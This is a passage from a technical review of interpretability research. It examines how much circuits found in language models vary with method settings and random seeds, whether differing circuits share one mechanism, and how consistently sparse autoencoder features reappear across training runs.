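| Two-point | sum | corrupted | 0.419 (16) | 0.071 (9) | 0.577 (16) |

The lowest score, 0.071, comes from a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit that share one of their 14 distinct edges. Sharing a second edge would have raised the score to 0.154. The circuits in the table have between 3 and 33 edges, so a single edge can change the score a lot.

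Differences in size also lower the scores. For Greater-Than, the 10-edge circuit could have scored at most 0.36 against the 28-edge median circuit, even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges. In the original Llama-3.2-1B, the two-point method found a 448-edge circuit for IOI, which scored only 0.016 against a seven-edge median circuit. That is the highest score possible for circuits of these sizes (7/448), so the larger circuit must contain all seven edges.

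*Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits across three seeds in models trained further to concentrate each behaviour in fewer edges. For IOI, the median Jaccard index was only 0.53, but the overlap coefficient showed that 93 per cent of the smaller circuit typically lay inside the larger. The two figures would be consistent if the larger circuit had about 1.7 times as many edges. If the circuits were equal in size, the same overlap coefficient would give a Jaccard index of 0.87.

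The Llama circuits for IOI also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. All seven made a different prediction from the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Five of them, with 3 to 12 edges, had the same error to two decimal places, so the choice of edges seems to matter little at this size. The table is therefore good evidence that settings affect very small circuits, but it doesn't show how they would affect larger circuits that work well.

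Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, varying the resampling, estimate and other settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the searches kept finding the same small part of the model, but the circuits differed much more in which of those 464 edges they included. About half of the edges appeared in at least 10 per cent of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30 per cent. The most frequent edge, from a late MLP to the output, appeared in 91.5 per cent, and the fiftieth most frequent appeared in 49 per cent.

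They also created corrupted inputs by adding varying amounts of random noise to the model's representation of the prompt. The circuits' overlap was most erratic at an intermediate noise level of about 0.2. Stronger noise changes what is being measured, from which edges respond to a small disturbance to which respond to a large one, so the erratic overlap isn't purely a failure of the method.

Settings matter in larger models too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. It compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which uses modified gradients, on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23 at the level of heads and MLPs, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a mean of 0.56.

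### Learned masks

Methods that train a mask can find different circuits from exactly the same data. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random initialisations, keeping the target sparsity fixed. They tested IOI, Greater-Than and a gendered-pronoun task, with targets that removed 97 to 99 per cent of edges. The circuits' sparsity and faithfulness hardly varied, but the Jaccard index across the 66 pairs of circuits for each task was generally between 0.5 and 0.7. At those values, two circuits of equal size share 67 to 82 per cent of their edges. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some edges are vital and others redundant.

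The circuits above differed only because of the random start. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), by contrast, deliberately pushed masks apart in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* by penalizing the reuse of edges from an earlier circuit. They found two IOI circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with a Jaccard index of only 0.041.

Results for other kinds of mask range from almost no overlap to perfect agreement. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) trained masks over the individual weights of GPT-2 small to find the weights that the model needs to express particular facts. Only about 3.7 per cent of the weights that appeared in any of three runs with different seeds appeared in all three. Requiring a weight to appear in all three runs is a stricter test than comparing two runs at a time. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), five masks over larger units were identical.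 That method doesn't sample the mask randomly, and the seeds affected things like the order of the training data.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trained masks for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B from five initialisations. It describes the pruning patterns as highly consistent and illustrates them with heat maps of the surviving attention heads. Heat maps are harder to compare with the other results than an overlap score would be.

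No published study appears to have measured how much a learned mask changes with the weight of its sparsity penalty. Methods that keep the k highest-scoring edges give nested circuits, since the top 200 edges are always among the top 500. Learned masks need not be nested, because training with a different penalty is a new optimisation problem that may have a different solution. This would be fairly easy to test, since Bhaskar and colleagues already trained masks at a range of target sparsities to compare their faithfulness, and someone could compare the edges in those masks too.

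### Components, neurons and features

How consistent a circuit is also depends on whether its units are large, like attention heads, or small, like individual neurons. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looked for circuits that detect repeated sequences in ESM-3 and ESM-C, two protein language models, using five random seeds. In both models, about 83 per cent of the attention heads that appeared in any circuit appeared in at least four of the five circuits. For neurons, the figure was 36 per cent in ESM-3 and 18 per cent in ESM-C.

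*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested how consistent circuits are across examples of a task. Each of 1,000 examples had its own circuit, made up of the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores. The task circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The paper measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covered.

With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6 per cent for components (heads and MLPs) and 3.9 per cent for neurons. With RelP, the medians were 78.4 and 4.5 per cent. The component figure also depends on how often a component must appear to be included in the task circuit. When the circuit included only components that appeared for every example, its mean coverage under EAP-IG was 38.5 per cent.

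Some of the consistency of component circuits arises because they consist mostly of MLPs, and the model has few MLPs to choose from. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLPs. The top 10 per cent contains about 24 components, and on average 20 to 24 of these were MLPs, depending on the task. Two circuits made up of 24 MLPs each would have to share at least 22.

The same study measured how specific each circuit is to its task. It took the accuracy a task lost when its own circuit was removed and subtracted the average accuracy it lost when each of the other five tasks' circuits was removed. For component circuits, which were consistent, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, so they were not specific to their task. The neuron circuits were inconsistent but specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. Replacing activations with their averages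 instead of zero gave a similar pattern.

Ideally, each SAE feature represents a single concept. The study tested these features in Gemma-2-2B, using publicly available SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer. Consistency averaged 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons and at least 91 per cent for components on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from one task, addition. SAEs with four times as many features did no better on the three tasks where the researchers tried them. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and about ten times smaller, but they were still inconsistent.

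The IOI results suggest one reason why. Removing the 256 features that appeared for at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

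## Do the different circuits found for one behaviour describe the same mechanism?

Two circuits can share few edges and still carry out the same computation. If that is true of the unstable circuits in the previous section, researchers who find different circuits may disagree about the model's wiring but still agree on how it does the task, which would make the instability much less worrying.

Some of the edges that vary probably don't matter. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), removed edges from the hand-built circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. Such optional edges can greatly reduce the overlap between circuits.

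When Shi and colleagues removed either circuit from GPT-2 small, the remaining model's scores still depended on the full model's scores, so both circuits had also left out some information relevant to the task.

### Redundancy

Even important edges can differ between circuits if the model contains redundant routes. Chen and colleagues, who found two IOI circuits with an overlap of only 0.041, proved a theorem about when this can happen. Suppose two sets of edges overlap little but contribute almost the same amounts to the output, so that swapping one for the other changes no logit by more than δ. The swap can lower the right answer's logit by at most δ and raise a wrong answer's by at most δ, so the right answer's lead shrinks by at most 2δ. If the lead was more than 2δ, both circuits give the same answer.

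The theorem assumes that the network is approximately linear and contains two such sets of edges. It therefore explains how two faithful circuits can differ, but not how often real models have this redundancy.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for redundancy among neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?"). This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("France") to the final answer ("Paris"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

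Two subsets with no neuron in common could often each change the preferred answer. Among the questions where the full group changed it, such pairs existed for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. They were more common when the model was less confident: they existed for 13 of 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results.

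The two groups of neurons in each pair may belong to the same mechanism. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so a few neurons can overturn a small lead. If 12 neurons together shift the answer by 8 logits and the lead is 3, you can often split them into two groups that each shift it by about 4, which is enough to overturn the lead.

### Non-identifiability in very small networks

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a large model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained these networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

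The researchers began by looking for circuits and then interpreting them. Many different circuits reproduced the XOR network's outputs without error. They could interpret the neurons in even one circuit as several different combinations of logic gates, all consistent with the neurons' activations.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed in more than one way, such as by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking whether only the first is 1 or only the second is 1. These algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. To test a candidate, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether both outputs changed in the same way. More than one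 algorithm passed this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could pass it in several different sets of neurons.

This is non-identifiability rather than sampling noise, which would disappear with enough data. XOR has only four possible inputs, so only a stricter criterion, not a larger sample, could rule out any of the explanations.

When a circuit is non-identifiable, the different circuits found for the behaviour can still describe the same mechanism. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but someone who only wants to know the algorithm could accept both. Different algorithms also passed the same test, which is a more serious problem.

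### Phantom specialisation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language model circuits with different edges behave differently. In the main task, copying, the model receives five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and it should predict the target.

The rule is the same for any words, so the researchers could change how common the words were without changing the task. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training text, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that drew from all four. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition they found three circuits, drawing new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

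Circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27 per cent of a circuit's edges, on average, appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. The mean Jaccard index in this model was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The gap was statistically reliable in every model but never larger than 0.032.

The researchers then tested each circuit on new prompts from the other bands. In the four larger models, average accuracy was 88 to 96 per cent on a circuit's own band and 86 to 95 per cent on the others. A circuit containing only edges found in at least three of the five conditions was about as accurate as a full circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialisation", because the circuits seem to specialise in words of a certain frequency but are about as accurate on other words. They attribute this to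 ACDC often having to choose between interchangeable edges, so that a small change in the prompts can change which ones it keeps.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt signalled whether to copy a word from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, separate tests confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had a mean overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. When the researchers tested a circuit on the other rule, it was right only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two rules' answers.

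A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those for the copying task. Circuits were at most 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on the others.

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. The four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But this worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the stream probably already contains the answer. The result suggests that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but they could still compute it differently.

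The researchers also took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges they describe as specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. However, in every model the gain on the same band matches the entire accuracy gap between the common edges and a full circuit. The added edges therefore probably included many that several bands shared, so gains on several bands would not be surprising.

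The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable either. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. In the agreement task, where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

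Circuits from different methods can differ much more in performance. For Pythia-1.4B, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's were 2 per cent accurate, compared with 88 per cent for ACDC's. The EAP-IG and ACDC circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.28, not far below the 0.385 for two ACDC circuits from the same band. Two circuits with a low Jaccard index can therefore perform almost equally well, or one can fail almost completely.

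### Similar steering vectors

As described earlier, two draws of example texts in *CircuitSteer* gave circuits that shared only some of their edges but produced very similar steering vectors (directions that change the model's behaviour). The vectors were less similar when the researchers changed the contrast texts (examples without the target behaviour). For toxicity, using general web text as the contrast texts reduced the edge overlap to 0.07 and the cosine similarity to 0.60, although the new vector still made the model less toxic. For sycophancy, even a new draw of contrast texts from the same dataset reduced the overlap to 0.20 and the cosine similarity to 0.45. The new vector lowered the model's sycophancy score by only 0.014, compared with 0.070 for the original.

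A shared effect on behaviour is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a method can make a model less toxic without finding the features that make it toxic. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing the trained SAE with a random projection still produced vectors that lowered the toxicity score by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method, and the text remained fluent.

### The case against a single mechanism

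The main evidence on the other side comes from Ajay Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment, which searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Each specification combined a discovery objective, patching method, type of corrupted prompt, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt template and seed, all taken from published implementations. One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

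A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each statement gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (few or many components). Two randomly chosen specifications gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent) was many components, mainly in early layers, and the second most common (28 per cent) was a few components, mainly in late layers.

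Mahale argues that these two statements contradict each other, but they may describe circuits of different sizes. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same statement, almost certainly the early-layer one, because no other statement about many components was common enough to cover them all. If so, they make up 87 per cent of the circuits behind that statement. A large circuit can lie mainly in early layers even if its ten highest-scoring edges are in late layers, so both statements could come from the same ranking of edges.

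Differences in circuit size also explain much of the low overlap. The median Jaccard index was 0.04. Mahale's counts of circuits at each size imply that in 47 per cent of pairs, one circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the other, and the index for such a pair can't exceed 0.04.

Circuit size explains only part of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only the layers, 27 per cent of pairs still led to different answers, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits of matching sizes. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about where the behaviour is located, but two reasonable analyses would disagree more than a quarter of the time.

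The analysts' choices contribute much more to this disagreement than sampling noise does. In this study the seed determines which prompts are in the sample, and comparing only specifications with the same seed lowered the 73 per cent by less than 0.1 percentage points. Comparing only those with the same evaluation metric lowered it by 14 points, to 59 per cent. Using more prompts would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

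### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

Mahale also tested whether the circuits behave alike. Two circuits agree on a prompt if both answer correctly or both answer incorrectly, and on average they agreed on 60 per cent of prompts. But some agreement is inevitable. Two circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on 82 per cent of prompts even if their errors are unrelated (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

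κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, and that phantom specialisation therefore can't explain why they differ.

A kappa near zero doesn't justify this conclusion. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were right about 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing between the two names, so they reveal little about how the model does the task. The largest circuits were about 95 per cent accurate. For them, a low kappa means only that their few errors fell on different prompts, which could easily happen if both circuits contained the model's mechanism but each lacked a different set of minor edges.

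Something similar seems to have happened in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples, which the researchers cite as evidence that the circuits do the same thing. But given their accuracy on their own bands, the circuits would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Their kappa was therefore probably close to zero as well, although the circuits worked nearly as well on each other's prompts as on their own. Because matching errors and matching performance are different tests, the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

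Mahale's stronger evidence is the 27 per cent disagreement about layers, but it comes from one author, one model and one task. Of the circuits that survived the threshold rule, 52 per cent used the same evaluation metric, because most circuits evaluated with the other three metrics failed the rule. Mahale registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but had not yet run the replication when the paper appeared.

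### How to tell the explanations apart

Circuits might differ because of estimation error, because the model has redundant routes, or because it processes different inputs in different ways. Each explanation would lead to different experimental results.

| Experiment | Estimation error | Redundant routes | Different mechanisms for different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the circuits again with many more prompts | Circuits become alike | Differences can persist | Differences between types of input persist |
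| Test each circuit on new inputs of the other's type | Any errors are about as common on both types | Both circuits work on both types | Each circuit fails on the other's type |
| Remove one circuit from the full model, then both | Results vary with the edges each circuit happens to include | Behaviour survives until both are gone | Removing one affects only its own type of input |

Bayat Makou and colleagues' results mostly fit the first two columns. They removed only one circuit at a time, and they acknowledge that they would need to remove several together to show that the model itself has independent routes. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and almost to zero for the rest, which suggests that no complete spare route lay outside the removed circuit. A shared core with interchangeable extra edges therefore seems more likely than two separate circuits in parallel, although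 the corrupted values that replaced the removed edges might also have disrupted a spare route.

Testing one circuit on another's inputs works only if the test removes all edges outside the circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge from any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. For the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, keeping these extra edges raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Two incomplete circuits with similar components could therefore look equally good because the test restores the edges each was missing.

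The choice of replacement values can also affect whether two circuits seem equivalent. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. The right answer's lead fell by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because they were nearly the same for every question. The zeroing result alone would normally count as good evidence that these neurons carry the answer. Two groups of neurons like this could therefore seem equivalent when zeroed, even if neither contains anything specific to the question.

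Different mechanisms that lead to the same output are harder to detect. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B. They estimated how much each internal feature contributed to each answer, and found that answers with similar meanings could depend on different features. This may mean that the model uses several mechanisms, but differences in wording could also explain it.

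Testing circuits on each other's inputs can't separate two algorithms that always give the same answer, such as the two for XOR. To tell algorithms apart, researchers have to compare their intermediate steps or find inputs on which they disagree. In the tiny XOR network, even changing the intermediate values left more than one algorithm possible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines when two interpretations are equivalent, treating an interpretation as more abstract than a circuit. It proves that similarity between internal representations can be used to describe this equivalence.

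Mahale's circuits would be good candidates for these experiments. One could take two circuits of equal size that do the task well but locate it in different layers, test them on new prompt templates, and then remove them from GPT-2 small separately and together. If each worked on every template and the behaviour disappeared only when both were removed, the disagreement about layers would reflect redundancy in the model. If removing either one destroyed the behaviour, both circuits would contain something the model needs, and neither set of layers would fully account for the mechanism.

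## How many sparse autoencoder features reappear under another seed?

Circuits built from SAE features can also vary because the features themselves can change when the SAE starts from different random weights. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) provided the first evidence on this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They found that SAEs with the usual L1 penalty learned similar features in GPT-2 small from two different seeds. The exception was a variant trained only to preserve the model's final predictions, which learned quite different features from each seed, so many sets of features could apparently produce the same predictions.

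### Nine dictionaries trained on the same text

Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement a year later. In their first comparison, two SAEs that reconstructed the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, shared 30 per cent. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more.

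They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, again with the same data in the same order. On average, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each new dictionary, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸). Some features must therefore appear in almost every dictionary and others in almost none. Together, the nine dictionaries contain roughly 100,000 features that appear in only one of them, about three times the number of features in a single dictionary.

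With nine dictionaries, the share of features found in only one was still falling slowly, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that falls to zero. Agreement between dictionaries fell with dictionary size and with the number of features that could be active at once, and it rose with longer training.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's training loss, which has many local minima. The Lasso has no poor local minima, but an SAE must also learn its dictionary, so two runs that start from different weights can reach different solutions.

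### Reappearance rates in 96 dictionaries

With only two dictionaries, you can't tell whether a missing feature was unlucky or is missing from most runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. They took one dictionary as the anchor and computed a reappearance rate for each of its features:

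p̂ = (number of other dictionaries that contain a match) / 95.

A feature counts as a match if its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original feature's. The reappearance rate is like the selection frequency in stability selection, except that each rerun changes the SAE's starting weights instead of the data.

The mean rate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95 dictionaries) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). Across their reports of this set-up, 45 to 52 per cent of features were stable and 8 to 10 per cent were unstable. That leaves 38 to 47 per cent between the two cutoffs, with an average rate of a little over 0.6, although they say that relatively few features lie in the middle. Comparing stable with unstable features therefore leaves out this middle group.

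A reappearance rate also differs from a selection frequency because there is no fixed list of candidates. Only features in the anchor dictionary get a rate, and features that most runs find are more likely to be in it. Suppose every run finds the same 100 features and also finds each of 1,000 others with probability 0.1. A typical dictionary would contain the 100 shared features and 100 of the others, with a mean reappearance rate of 0.55. But 1,000 of the 1,100 possible features, or 91 per cent, would each be missing from most runs. A mean of 0.75 is also compatible with a large pool of features that most runs miss.

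As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens.

The shares varied a good deal between models and layers, as this selection of their results for TopK SAEs shows.

| Model and layer | Unstable (16,384 features) | Stable (16,384 features) | Unstable (65,536 features) | Stable (65,536 features) |
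|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% | 8.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% | 5.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% | 2.0% | 50.9% |

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less across seeds. The same holds here for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, but in layer 4 of GPT-2 the larger dictionary was more stable.

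### Why one study found 42 per cent and the other 75

The mean reappearance rate is the average share of one dictionary's features that have a match in another, so it is the right figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent. Both studies used a cutoff of 0.7, so the cutoff can't explain the gap between their results. It does affect the absolute numbers, since the stable share fell in every type of SAE when Gerasimov and colleagues raised it.

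The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching made almost no difference in either study. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, the old and new sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

Differences in model and dictionary size do not fully explain the gap either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, the same dictionary size and model as in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment. In layer 7, 57 per cent of those features were stable, so the mean rate would be at least 0.54 even if all the others had a rate of zero.

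The two studies still differ in two ways. Paulo and Belrose matched features on both encoder and decoder vectors, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs also reconstructed MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. Neither study applied both matching rules to the same dictionaries, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

The stricter rule probably also helps explain why Paulo and Belrose found that 35 per cent of features appeared in only one of nine dictionaries, while Gerasimov and colleagues classed at most 10 per cent as unstable in their main set-up.

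### What unstable features respond to

In the main GPT-2 experiment, unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. To test how much each kind mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of features from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result through the rest of the model. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, so the unstable groups had about 1.6 times as many activations in total. Even so, removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions. These are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter a great deal on the few inputs where it is active.

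The researchers also had a language model write a short description of each feature from texts that activate it. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word. Stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable features and 32 per cent for stable ones. In a test of 100 features, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy using only the descriptions.

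How often a feature is active only roughly predicts whether it will reappear under another seed. Paulo and Belrose found that all nine dictionaries usually shared the most frequently active features, but a significant number of features without counterparts were active more often than shared ones.

### Different features in the same subspace

If an unstable feature is missing from another dictionary, the other SAE may not represent that part of the model's activity, or it may divide it up differently. For example, suppose one SAE learns three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. It can reconstruct any point in the plane from at most two of them, using only positive activations. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a set that works equally well on average over the plane. But each new direction is 60 degrees from the nearest old one, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature counts as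 reappearing, even though both sets span the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their GPT-2 dictionaries. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a set of vectors spreads over. For equally large sets of features, it was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and 620 for stable ones, out of a possible 768. They also found that the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features captured nearly as much of another dictionary's unstable features as of the first dictionary's own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one dictionary worked almost as well in another.

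So the unstable features do recur as a group, although the "lower-rank" region still takes up well over half of the available dimensions.

To test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane (a subspace of rank 2). Each data vector was the unweighted sum of eight randomly chosen features. They then trained TopK SAEs on these vectors with several seeds.

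At least two of the 20 features in the plane are active together in about half of the vectors. Their sum is a point in the plane that many other pairs of directions could also produce, so an SAE can reconstruct these vectors well without learning the true directions. The 80 general features don't have this problem because they are spread over far more dimensions.

As expected, the SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, and nearly every run found them again. The learned versions of the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly, but the subspace they spanned was still more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

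Rotation within the plane probably isn't the whole explanation, however. With only three evenly spaced directions in a plane, a random fourth would fall within the 0.7 cutoff of one of them about 76 per cent of the time. The rate of 0.25 therefore suggests that many of the learned directions pointed partly out of the plane. In GPT-2, by contrast, rotation alone could make features almost impossible to match, because the subspace has 450 dimensions. The closest of 1,300 random directions there would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.2.

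The true directions could still be partly recovered. The researchers selected vectors on which the SAE used exactly one unstable feature and subtracted the contribution of the stable ones. What remained should be close to a single true feature in the plane, so they clustered the remainders and used each cluster's centre as a new direction. These directions matched the true features much better. But the procedure requires the number of true features, which nobody knows for a language model.

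Gerasimov and colleagues present the model as one mechanism that can produce unstable features, and they don't claim that it produces all of them.

### A transformer with random weights

Many researchers judge features by whether a language model can explain them. In Gerasimov and colleagues' version of this test, the model writes a description of a feature, then uses that description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. Stable features scored higher on average and were about 4.5 times as likely to have perfect scores.

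As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the resulting features still got high explanation scores. Even a random network receives different vectors for different words, so a feature can respond to a recognisable group of words.

Reappearance rates, by contrast, clearly separated the two models. Over a wide range of cosine cutoffs, the trained model's dictionaries had a large group of stable features, while the random model's dictionaries had very few and most of their features were unstable. The stable features in the trained model are unlikely to be merely a by-product of how SAEs learn, because the same procedure produced few of them in the random model.

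A good explanation of a feature is weak evidence that another run would find the same feature. One of Paulo and Belrose's features was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest counterpart in the other run's dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single SAE probably misses a number of interpretable features. On that view, the citation feature describes a real pattern in the text that only one of the two runs happened to learn.

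### Average similarity between dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent their dictionaries are. They propose a measure called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of d features, it is

PW-MCC(A, B) = max over σ of (1/d) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_σ(i))|,

where σ is a one-to-one pairing of the features. In other words, it is the average similarity under the best possible pairing. It has no cutoff, so a pair with a similarity of 0.69 counts almost as much as one with 0.71. But it can't be converted into a share of features found again. A score of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.8, or that 80 per cent of pairs are identical and the rest are perpendicular.

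The best PW-MCC scores were 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.79 for Gemma-2-2B, both with TopK SAEs. L1 SAEs scored only 0.47 and 0.57, which reverses the ranking in the other two studies. These are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest score.

In the Pythia-160M dictionaries, 83 per cent of pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.58. A language model rated the descriptions of 20 such pairs 8.3 out of 10 on average for similarity in meaning, compared with 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest cosine similarity. Frequently active features were again more consistent, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 for features active on more than 26,700 tokens per million and 0.51 for those active on fewer than 2.4 per million.

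Low agreement between runs doesn't always mean the features are wrong. In an experiment on artificial data, Song and colleagues gave each SAE 160 features to learn 80 true ones. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but only 0.77 to those from other runs. The first figure covers only the 80 best-matching features, while the second also includes the 80 surplus ones, which different runs can use differently. When the SAEs had only 80 features for 800 true ones, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Having too many or too few features can therefore reduce agreement, but only having too few severely limits what the SAE can recover.

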